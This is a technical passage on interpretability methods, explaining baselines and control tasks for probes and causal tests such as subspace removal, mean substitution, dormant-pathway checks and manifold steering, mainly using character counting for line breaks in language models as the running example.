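A response curve describes a head only on the text used to measure it. Luger and colleagues re-examined one of the early heads that help Haiku compute line width, using a broad range of text. The head attends from one line break to the previous one, as expected, but it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours form separate clusters.

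A correct description of a behaviour can still miss its limits. In the examples, the head seemed to handle every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tried each year in the same prompt, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Wrapped prose would clearly show the head's response to line width but give almost no sign of its other two behaviours.

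## Ruling out easier explanations for a successful probe

A probe can predict the character count even if the model never counts characters. For example, the probe could be reading the number of tokens since the last line break, which is strongly correlated with the character count. It makes sense to start with the checks that need only the text, since they are the quickest.

### What the text alone predicts

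A surface baseline predicts the quantity from simple properties of the text, without using any activations. For character counts, the obvious properties are the number of tokens since the last line break and the length of the current token.

This baseline can be surprisingly strong. Suppose that token lengths average 4.5 characters and vary independently with a standard deviation of 2.5. After n tokens, the count is then about 4.5n, with a standard deviation of 2.5√n. A line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, so n averages 17 and the typical error is

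√(2.5² × 17) ≈ 10.3 characters

which corresponds to an R² of about 0.94. Adding the length of the current token reduces the error only to about 10, because that token is just one of many in the line.

Haiku's probes, with an error of 5 characters, clearly beat this baseline, but the regressions on open models do not. Even the best one in T-Tech's study had an error of nearly 16 characters. A regression does badly on a strongly curved representation, so these models may still count characters. However, the scores don't rule out that they only count tokens.

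A more direct check is to hold the number of tokens fixed, for example by testing the probe only on the twentieth token of each line. Under the same assumptions, the true character counts at those tokens have a standard deviation of about 11. A probe that uses only the number of tokens would predict the same count for all of them. If the predictions rise with the true count, the probe must be using something else.

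A probe can also predict the count from a token's position in the document. If every text starts at the beginning of a line, position in the document equals position in the line until the first break, and it still predicts position in the line fairly well for a few lines after that. Leaving out the first few lines removes most of this information.

A baseline can also be too strong. Adding up the lengths of all the tokens since the last break gives the exact count and would beat any probe. But the model has to do that same calculation, so it is not a shortcut.

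The probes in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), for example, predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer was right 66.9% of the time, but guessing from only the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time. A probe with 85% accuracy would therefore look impressive compared with always guessing the more common answer, but would barely improve on guessing from the last word.

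The baseline is an estimate and has its own uncertainty. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to test whether models had seen benchmark questions during training, and corrected for surface differences between the two sets of questions. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun included the uncertainty of the correction.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

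The simplest control for the probe itself is to shuffle the labels and train again. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a task with three possible answers in 13 models. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with the real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones, which is close to chance. A score well above chance would have suggested a fault in the procedure, such as test examples that also appeared in the training data. *SubTokenTest* (2026), which probed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for how often each character occurs in a string, shuffled the activations instead, which also breaks the link between activations and labels.

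A probe may succeed because it has memorised individual words. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new text. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead uses a control task that gives every distinct word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels on new sentences only if it recognises the word and has memorised its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

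Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

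The large non-linear probe is barely better than the linear one on real tags but much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Making either probe smaller raised its selectivity and barely lowered its accuracy.

The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's first and second layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may be because word identity is easier to read there.

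### Building a control for ordered values

A researcher can build the same control for character counts by giving each distinct token a random count drawn from the distribution of real counts. For example, every "called" might get 17 and every "tin" 103. The researcher then trains a second probe family on these labels, with the same layer, texts and penalty.

Selectivity can be negative for a quantity that depends on context. Wang and colleagues found this for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and its distance from the word it depends on. They tested two models from Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. The random labels depend only on the word itself, which is easy to read from the activations, while the real labels depend on the rest of the sentence. The probes for both quantities still improved steadily during Pythia's training.

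Character counts depend on context too. Probes with a typical error of 5 characters find the exact count for only about 8% of tokens, and a control family that memorised the most common tokens could easily score higher. So it is best to report both scores as well as their difference, and to compare errors in characters as well as exact accuracy.

For character counts, position in the line is probably a bigger concern than memorised tokens, since most tokens can occur almost anywhere in a line. A control can target position directly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that separate successful from failed hidden states. It shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, so that each position kept its success rate. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.28 for LLaMA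 3.1 8B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

For line breaking, the equivalent is to shuffle the character counts among tokens at the same position in their lines, for example among all twentieth tokens. With the token lengths assumed above, the control probes would have an error of about 10 characters. The difference between this error and the real probes' error measures how much the real probes read beyond the number of tokens.

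*Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves how the labels change from token to token. For nested brackets, position alone allows 24.2% accuracy. Control probes trained on the swapped labels stayed within 0.1 percentage points of that, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%. To apply the same control to character counts, a researcher would give each line the counts from another line.

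### Objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that a representation encodes a property or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

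I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. The difference between them is the information the representation carries about the property. Any probe gives a lower bound on this information (apart from sampling error), and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex.

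The same reasoning implies that activations can't contain more information about a property than the text that produced them. This is obvious for character counts, since the text determines the count exactly. The relevant question for a probe family is therefore how easily the count can be read from the activations. Linear probes are a sensible way to test this because attention heads also read activations through linear maps. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

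In place of random labels, they propose a control function c, which removes part of the representation. The information gain is

H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their control function c kept the identity of each word and removed its context. For parts of speech in eleven languages, BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five, which suggests that the word itself usually determines its part of speech. For character counts, c could keep only the number of tokens since the last break. If the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 characters under this restriction and 5 without it, the gain is log₂(10/5), or 1 bit. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued, from theory and experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent as long as the control is random.

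Another problem is that control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave each word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels from GPT-2, using either its trained weights or random ones. With random weights, accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a non-linear one. If the control measured only the probe's ability to memorise, the scores would have stayed the same. Training GPT-2 evidently makes words easier to identify, so low selectivity may come from the representation rather than an overly powerful probe.

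This can even reverse a ranking of probes. Li and colleagues also tested a learned prompt that gets the model itself to answer. Of the three methods, it had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2. But on the random network, it barely beat always guessing the most common part of speech, while the other two methods learned a good deal about real parts of speech.

Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting them, along with how stable the results are across random seeds and data splits. Some studies combine several controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used shuffled labels, a baseline built from the words of the text, and activations randomly compressed to 64 numbers. It notes that the compressed activations still contain some of the original information, so their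 score doesn't measure chance performance.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained network shows how much a probe can read from information that passes through the architecture without any learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper turns the comparison into a statistical test. A researcher resets the network's weights at random B times, trains the same probe on each version, and calculates

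p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

When the paper applied this test to the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, every layer beat random guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks. The paper stresses that the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it comes from the token embeddings and survives random layers.

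In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160m's activations. The control kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers, which isolates what those layers add. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and the random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers improved on the embeddings only slightly, but by the last layer they were clearly better than the random ones.

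A probe on the embeddings should do badly at predicting a count that depends on earlier tokens. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) probed Llama-3.2-1B for the number of times a token had been repeated. R² was −0.17 at the embeddings and above 0.99 from the first layer on, so the network must have computed the count.

Random layers could still pass on a little information about the character count. Untrained attention heads typically attend almost evenly to all earlier tokens. If a text begins with a line break, that break makes up 1/n of the average after n tokens, which reveals how many tokens the first line contains so far. On later lines, even attention can't distinguish the tokens since the last break from those before it.

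The geometric analysis is also worth repeating on the random network, since smooth data alone can produce wave-like components. Sparse features need the same comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and scored written descriptions of the features by how well they predicted when the features would be active. The scores were similar for trained and random networks, so a feature that seems easy to describe may not be something the model learned.

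### Harder test sets

The choice of test set can expose shortcuts that a random split hides:

| What to keep out of the training data | What a drop in the score suggests |
|---|---|
| Whole documents | The probes use names, topics or formatting from particular passages |
| Some distinct tokens, chosen at random | The probes have memorised which counts usually go with which tokens |
| Some line widths | The probes rely on line width as well as the count |

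Testing probes on tokens held out of training also affects the control task. When Wang and colleagues did this with probes for the frequency of word sequences, the control probes could not predict random labels for sequences absent from their training data. Their R² was therefore negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probes' score. In such cases, the real probes' score on the held-out sequences is more informative than selectivity.

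Examples that share a feature the probes might exploit should be held out together. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* held out whole types of scenario because the same events recur within a type.

### Four ordered quantities in three open models

Bassi and Tomar show why these checks matter. They tested whether the geometry found in Haiku also appears for bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B, they trained probes on 4,000 tokens and tested them on another 1,000.

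| Quantity | Values | Best test score, in the same order of models | Components for 90% of the variance of the class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 54%, 53%, 57% | 1 |
| Indentation level | 0 to 5 | 94%, 95%, 94% | 2 to 3 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 98%, 99.6%, 99% | 1 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 75%, 82%, 80% | 1 to 4 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 0 to 8 | R² of 0.54, 0.55, 0.69 | 4 to 5 |

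The bracket probes scored at least 99% on their training data, but much of what they learned did not carry over to new tokens. Bassi and Tomar attribute this to shortcuts based on particular bracket characters, though the probes' capacity alone may be enough to explain it. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a linear classifier can usually fit even random yes-or-no labels perfectly if there are fewer than twice as many points as dimensions. A control family trained on random depths would show how much of the 99% comes from memorisation.

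Test scores of 53% to 57% are far above the 9% expected from guessing among eleven depths, so the activations contain some information about bracket depth. The paper also argues that the current token largely determines depth, so the embeddings already encode it. This is hard to reconcile with those scores, and a closing bracket is the same token at depth 2 and depth 7.

Number size is readable but follows no orderly curve, and its sparse features are disorderly too. In the two Gemma models, 10 to 12 of the top 20 features at the best layer had a sharp peak, but none rose or fell steadily with number size. The stronger evidence of disorder is that the features responded erratically. The lack of steady features is not a problem in itself, because Haiku's count features also rise and then fall.

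Bassi and Tomar then looked for attention heads that rearrange the values, as Haiku's boundary heads do. They passed the class means through each head's query weights and measured the distance between every pair of values before and after. Their twist score is

1 − (correlation between the two sets of distances)

so a head that preserves the relative distances scores 0. A separate score measures whether the values are still in order along the first principal component after this step, using a rank correlation that ignores its sign.

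| Quantity | Highest twist, Gemma models | Highest twist, Qwen3-4B | Order score of the Qwen3-4B heads with high twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation level | 0.21 and 0.33 | 0.80 | At least 0.77 |
| Size of a number | 0.21 and 0.29 | 0.72 | At most 0.23 |

Qwen3-4B thus has heads that strongly rearrange both quantities, but they keep only the indentation levels in order. A high twist score alone could therefore lead a researcher to mistake a head that scrambles the values for one that performs an ordered calculation. The order score can mislead too, because with only six indentation levels, a random arrangement reaches 0.77 about one time in ten. Several heads scoring 0.77 or higher are better evidence than one, but they are not independent because they all start from the same class means.

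The last experiment replaced a token's projection onto the top three principal components of the class means with the projection from a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the probe's accuracy by 49 percentage points from 93%, while replacing three random directions had almost no effect. This shows that the information the probe uses is concentrated in those three dimensions. However, random directions are an easy comparison because they contain very little of the variation in the activations. Comparing against the three directions in which activations vary most overall would be a stricter test. As Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, the experiment measures the probe's accuracy and not the model's behaviour, so it can't show whether the model uses these dimensions when it writes code.

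### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows that this kind of probe could not read the quantity at that layer and token, with those labels and that much data. Belinkov quotes early studies that took low accuracy as a sign that the information was missing. Barez and colleagues list that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing.

A probe may fail because it uses the wrong labels, such as disc colours in OthelloGPT, or the wrong tokens, such as tokens other than line breaks when probing for line width in Haiku.

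A model's behaviour can show that it has information a probe fails to find. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) used probes to look for a circular arrangement of an answer's digits in small arithmetic models, just before the models began to write the answer. Some of the probes did poorly even though the models solved the problems, and the paper concludes that those models store the digits in another format.

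Too little training data can also lower the score. When Wang and colleagues cut the training data for their part-of-speech probes to 1/64 of its original size, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. If the score still rises as the researcher adds data, the probe has not reached its limit.

A positive control checks whether the probe could have succeeded. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gave Gemma-4-31B-it a choice between two routes and used a probe to try to read a point on the route the model did not take. To succeed, the probe had to be right on both of two related prompts. It succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only simple features of the text and the model's choice. In follow-up tests, the same probe could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt, so its failure revealed little about the model.

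Sion then redesigned the experiment and required the new probe to identify a point on the chosen route at least 80% of the time. It first reached 39.9%, but using a different layer and more data raised this to 88.6%. For the route not taken, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval ran from 48.0% to 55.7%, so a large advantage over guessing is unlikely for this probe, but an advantage of a few percentage points is still possible.

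If a family of character-count probes fails, a good positive control would be to train probes for the length of the current token on the same layer with the same procedure. If those probes also fail, the most likely cause is the set-up.

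## Testing whether the model uses what the probes find

Even a probe that passes all of these checks shows only that the activations contain the character count in a readable form. Later layers may not use it. To find out, researchers have to change the count inside the model, or alter the input so that the model miscounts, and see whether the line breaks change.

### Information that a model stores but does not need

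Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. Comparison networks trained on the same number of examples in mixed tenses. Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences from both sets of networks. Across four designs, the probes were right 80% to 83% of the time after mixed training and 78% to 83% after past-tense training, where guessing would give 50%.

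Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but again it made little difference whether tense could help with the task. In an artificial task, the networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter c appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller hidden layers kept less of this information.

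In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's final activations. They trained a linear classifier for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then had to predict words from the altered activations. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time because its input included the words it had to predict.

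| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
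| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes read the start of a phrase more accurately than grammatical relations, yet removing the information about phrase starts did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was below 0.1 in absolute value, though six properties are too few to estimate it well. Removing grammatical relations also meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations (last column), and removing any 738 dimensions would ruin word prediction. The result for grammatical relations is therefore much less informative than the one for parts of speech.

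A model may still use a property even if removing it does no damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so BERT may use this information slightly in that setting. A later layer can also rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When they left the words visible and removed information about the 12 parts of speech from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A language model could similarly rebuild a character count from the token lengths.

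### Removing the count from Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues started with a removal test. They took the leading principal components of the 150 class means and deleted that part of the activation at one early layer. If the columns of U are these components, the new activation is

x_new = x − UUᵀx

They then measured the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability Haiku gives the correct next token. The effect was large only where the next token was a line break. As a baseline, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

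Comparing line breaks with other tokens is a stronger control than removing a small random subspace, which is an easy comparison, as in Bassi and Tomar's experiment. If the removal had damaged Haiku in general, the loss would have risen for ordinary words as well. But the test doesn't isolate the count, because the same subspace could also hold a signal that the text has line breaks at all, and deleting that signal would produce the same pattern.

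### Replacing one count with another

The second test changes the count and leaves the rest of the activation in place. In the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the class mean for the true count of 42 and added the class mean for another count c:

x_new = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They tried a range of values for c and recorded how strongly Haiku predicted a line break for each. They made the change at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". To keep the two counts consistent, they set the count at "also" to 6 less than the count at "called" (the true difference is 7). Changing several layers presumably makes it harder for Haiku to restore the true count.

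The task determines where the switch should happen. With a limit of 50, "aluminum" and its space fit only if the count is 41 or less. Haiku should therefore favour a line break at 42 and the word at clearly lower counts. If its count is as noisy as the probes suggest, the change between the two should be gradual.

The intervention did change the prediction. It also worked when the team restricted the change to the six-dimensional subspace of the class means:

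x_new = x + UUᵀ(μ_c − μ₄₂)

So six dimensions are enough to control the line break in this prompt. The team repeated both tests on the number of characters remaining, which Haiku represents in about two dimensions. Removing those dimensions again had a large effect only before line breaks, and substituting another value changed the prediction for "aluminum". Haiku appears to use both the count and the number of characters remaining, which its boundary heads compute from the count.

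One weakness is that adding μ₁₂₀ may also signal a wide line, unless the class means come from text of a single width.

### Why the directions came from class means

Both tests used directions from class means, not from the probes' weight vectors. This choice can decide the outcome of a removal test. In the earlier two-unit example, the activation is (s + d, d), where s is the value and d is noise, and the best probe is (1, −1). Deleting the probe's direction leaves

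(d + s/2, d + s/2)

The probe now outputs zero on every token, but half of s is still in each unit. A later layer that reads unit 1 will therefore receive that half. Deleting the stored direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, d), which contains none of s. A test that deletes the probe's direction could thus wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the value.

Repeating the deletion, as Elazar and colleagues did, would eventually remove s. But the second deletion would also remove d and everything else in the two units. This may be one reason their method needed hundreds of directions. A family of 150 probes spans up to 149 directions after centring, so deleting its whole space even once is a crude intervention.

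Todd and colleagues deleted both kinds of direction in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how far, in characters, the model's first predicted line break fell from the target width. At a width of 150, deleting the top three components of the class means at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Deleting the directions of three regression probes, one for the count and two for the sine and cosine of its angle on the helix, had little effect for widths up to 150, the range that the probes covered.

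The two-unit example would predict this difference, but the paper doesn't test that explanation. The three probes may instead have missed some of the variation between counts. Either way, someone who deleted only the probe directions could have concluded that Llama hardly uses the count.

The same distinction applies to the Haiku tests. They show that Haiku uses the subspace in which the class means vary, but not that any part of Haiku reads the count along the probes' weight vectors.

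### Subspaces with more than one use

Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found with PCA or from features may also hold other information. Models can store more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions, which is called superposition. This works best when the features that share a direction are rarely active together. The researchers argue that the problem is smaller here because the count subspace is active on nearly every token, so another feature stored there would constantly interfere with it.

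The small effect on ordinary words supports this, but only for the wrapped prose in the test. Haiku might use the same dimensions for something else on text without line breaks. Measuring the loss on such text after removing those dimensions would show whether it does. This is worth checking because Luger and colleagues found that one of Haiku's line-width heads has several functions.

### Dormant pathways

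An intervention can also change the output by a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units: (x, 0, x)

output: 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only unit 3 passes the input on. For an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). Suppose we replace the part of this activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part for an input of 5. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The replacement produces this output by using the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, although neither unit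 normally passes the input to the output.

The team looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, say that John gives something to someone, and stop just before the recipient's name. The right answer is Mary, the name that has appeared only once. An earlier study had found that certain attention heads pass on which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The team used an optimisation method to find the single direction whose replacement most strongly made GPT-2 favour the wrong name. The correct name's lead is its score minus the other name's score, and the second column below gives the average share of that lead that each replacement removed.

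| What the team replaced | Lead removed | Predictions that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on anything later. To check whether a direction relies on a dormant pathway, Makelov and colleagues recommend deleting its disconnected part and repeating the replacement. A large drop in the effect, like the one in the third row, suggests that it does.

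Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, unit 3 is plainly the right answer. But the output depends only on the activation along (0, 2, 1), so part of the unit 3 direction counts as disconnected. Deleting that part leaves the replacement with only 20% of its effect, so the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5.

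The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40% of its effect, so the check ranks it above the correct one. Both figures assume the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the check can't identify the misleading direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden units makes the two directions swap roles.

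Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of GPT-2 share the signal, so one part can matter even if changing it alone does not switch the answer. The top row of the table is harder to dismiss, because replacing the whole MLP activation with one that a real sentence produces did not favour the wrong name. The effect of the single direction must therefore come from a combination of old and new activations that real sentences do not produce. Wu and colleagues would not call this effect an illusion, but it is a poor guide to what GPT-2 normally does.

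Substituting class means largely avoids the problem. A dormant direction has the same average at every count, so it cancels out of μ_c − μ₄₂ and is at right angles to the components of the class means. Probe weights can include such a direction, as in the two-unit example, where adding (1, −1) also alters unit 2. Haiku's interventions were also in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the problem than MLP activations.

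The six-dimensional version still leaves out 5% of the variation between class means, so it could separate two effects that normally cancel. Substituting the entire class mean avoids this problem.

### Misleading the counting heads with text

Researchers can also test the mechanism without artificial activations, by changing only the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues examined Haiku's counting heads on other kinds of text. In git diffs, which record changes to source code, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended to @@ instead. Diffs use @@ as a delimiter, so it can make sense to start counting there.

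The team then inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. As predicted, the heads attended partly to @@, and the insertion disrupted the line-break prediction. The team next tried 180 pairs of characters at the same positions, half of them a repeated character, to see whether any odd pair would do this. Without an insertion, the line break had a probability of 0.79. Most pairs changed this probability moderately and left the line break as the top prediction, and repeated characters were no more disruptive than different ones. A few pairs had a much larger effect, most of them common in code or used as delimiters, such as >> and }}. Pairs that the heads attended to more also tended to change the prediction more.

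The effect carried over to the task of picking the shorter of two pieces of text, and it held for either order of the options. This makes it less likely that @@ only affects Haiku's line-breaking behavior.

The link between attention and prediction is still a correlation across pairs. Pairs that are common in code might both shift the heads' attention and lead Haiku to predict code, where lines end differently. A researcher could insert @@ but force the heads to keep their original attention. If Haiku then predicted the line break again, the shift in attention would be what had stopped it from doing so.

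It is also unclear which quantity changes. If @@ makes the current line seem shorter, "aluminum" should seem to fit, but if it makes the earlier lines seem shorter, the word should seem even less likely to fit. Running the probe families for character count and line width on the altered prompt would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Training a model towards a cleaner helix

If Llama uses the helix, making the helix more regular might improve its line breaks. Todd and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights in the first six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained these weights only to move the average activation for each count towards a position on an ideal helix, measured along the three probe directions at layer 5, and to control how widely the tokens scattered around those averages. They did not score the model's predictions during training. The table gives the average error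 over widths up to 300, along with results for other training targets.

| Training target | Error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 13.5 |
| The correct next token | 4.6 |
| A helix along the three probe directions | 7.3 |
| The count itself, along one probe direction | 7.9 |
| A helix along three random directions | 10.6 |
| A helix along the top three components of the class means | 13.2 |

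Training on the helix achieved about 70% of the improvement from ordinary training. It is doubtful how much the helix itself contributed, because training a single probe to output the correct count did nearly as well, and a helix in random directions gave almost half of the gain. The helix along the components of the class means barely helped, although deleting those components had done the most damage. Training on the helix also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, compared with 64.9% after ordinary training.

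The team next copied the improved helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one. This lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the improvement must depend on other changes in the activations. The copied coordinates lie along probe directions, which had also mattered little in the removal test. Copying the activations along the 1,024 directions where the two models differed most lowered the error to 9.3.

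A second task shows more clearly how training one representation can improve another. Llama answered questions such as "What month is four months after June?" correctly 36.3% of the time. Todd and colleagues trained its representations of the starting month and the number of months towards ideal circles, which raised accuracy to 73.3%. The best ordinary training reached 71.9%. The choice of directions mattered here, because training towards circles in random directions lowered accuracy to 28.4%.

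Copying the improved circles back into the original model had almost no effect, as before (37.3%). Copying the 16 directions with the largest differences gave 68.9%. These directions mostly represented the sum of the two numbers, which the training had not targeted. Better performance after such training therefore suggests that the chosen representation contributes to the task, but not that later layers read it along the trained directions.

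### Steering along the curve

The interventions in Haiku jump from one class mean to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path between the means also matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers were days, months, letters or ages, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, they fitted a smooth curve through the class means. They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the predictions over 16 prompts.

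Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, it tended to jump between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes words unrelated to the task became more likely than any single answer. This may be because a straight line between distant days passes close to the centre of the circle. Tuesday and Friday, for example, are three sevenths of a circle apart, or 154 degrees. The midpoint of the line between them points halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, as it should, but is only 22% as far from the centre as the days themselves. The signal for the day is then so weak that other parts of the activation can dominate.

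To measure this, the team fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary predictions and added up how far the steered predictions strayed from it:

| Answers | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight line deviated 2.8 times as far. This result agrees with *The Shape of Beliefs*, where straight-line steering made the predicted distribution too wide, and adds the comparison that Modell's steering test lacked.

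The team also worked backwards, choosing a sequence of natural-looking predictions and searching for activations that would produce it. The fitted curve matched these activations better than a straight line did, accounting for 77% of their variation against 42% for days, and 47% against 24% for ages. The search covered only 32 of the dimensions that the team had used to fit the curve, so it could not have found a very different route elsewhere in the activation.

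In all four tasks, the quantity on the curve is also the answer, and layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model. Wurgaft and colleagues list controlling intermediate quantities as future work. A character count is such a quantity, because Llama never has to output it. A researcher could extend the test to line breaking by steering the count at layer 5 from 20 to 100 along both paths, in text with a known line width and next word. If later layers depend on the curve, steering along it should make the line break likely at the correct count, while steering along the straight line should make it likely at the wrong count or not at all.
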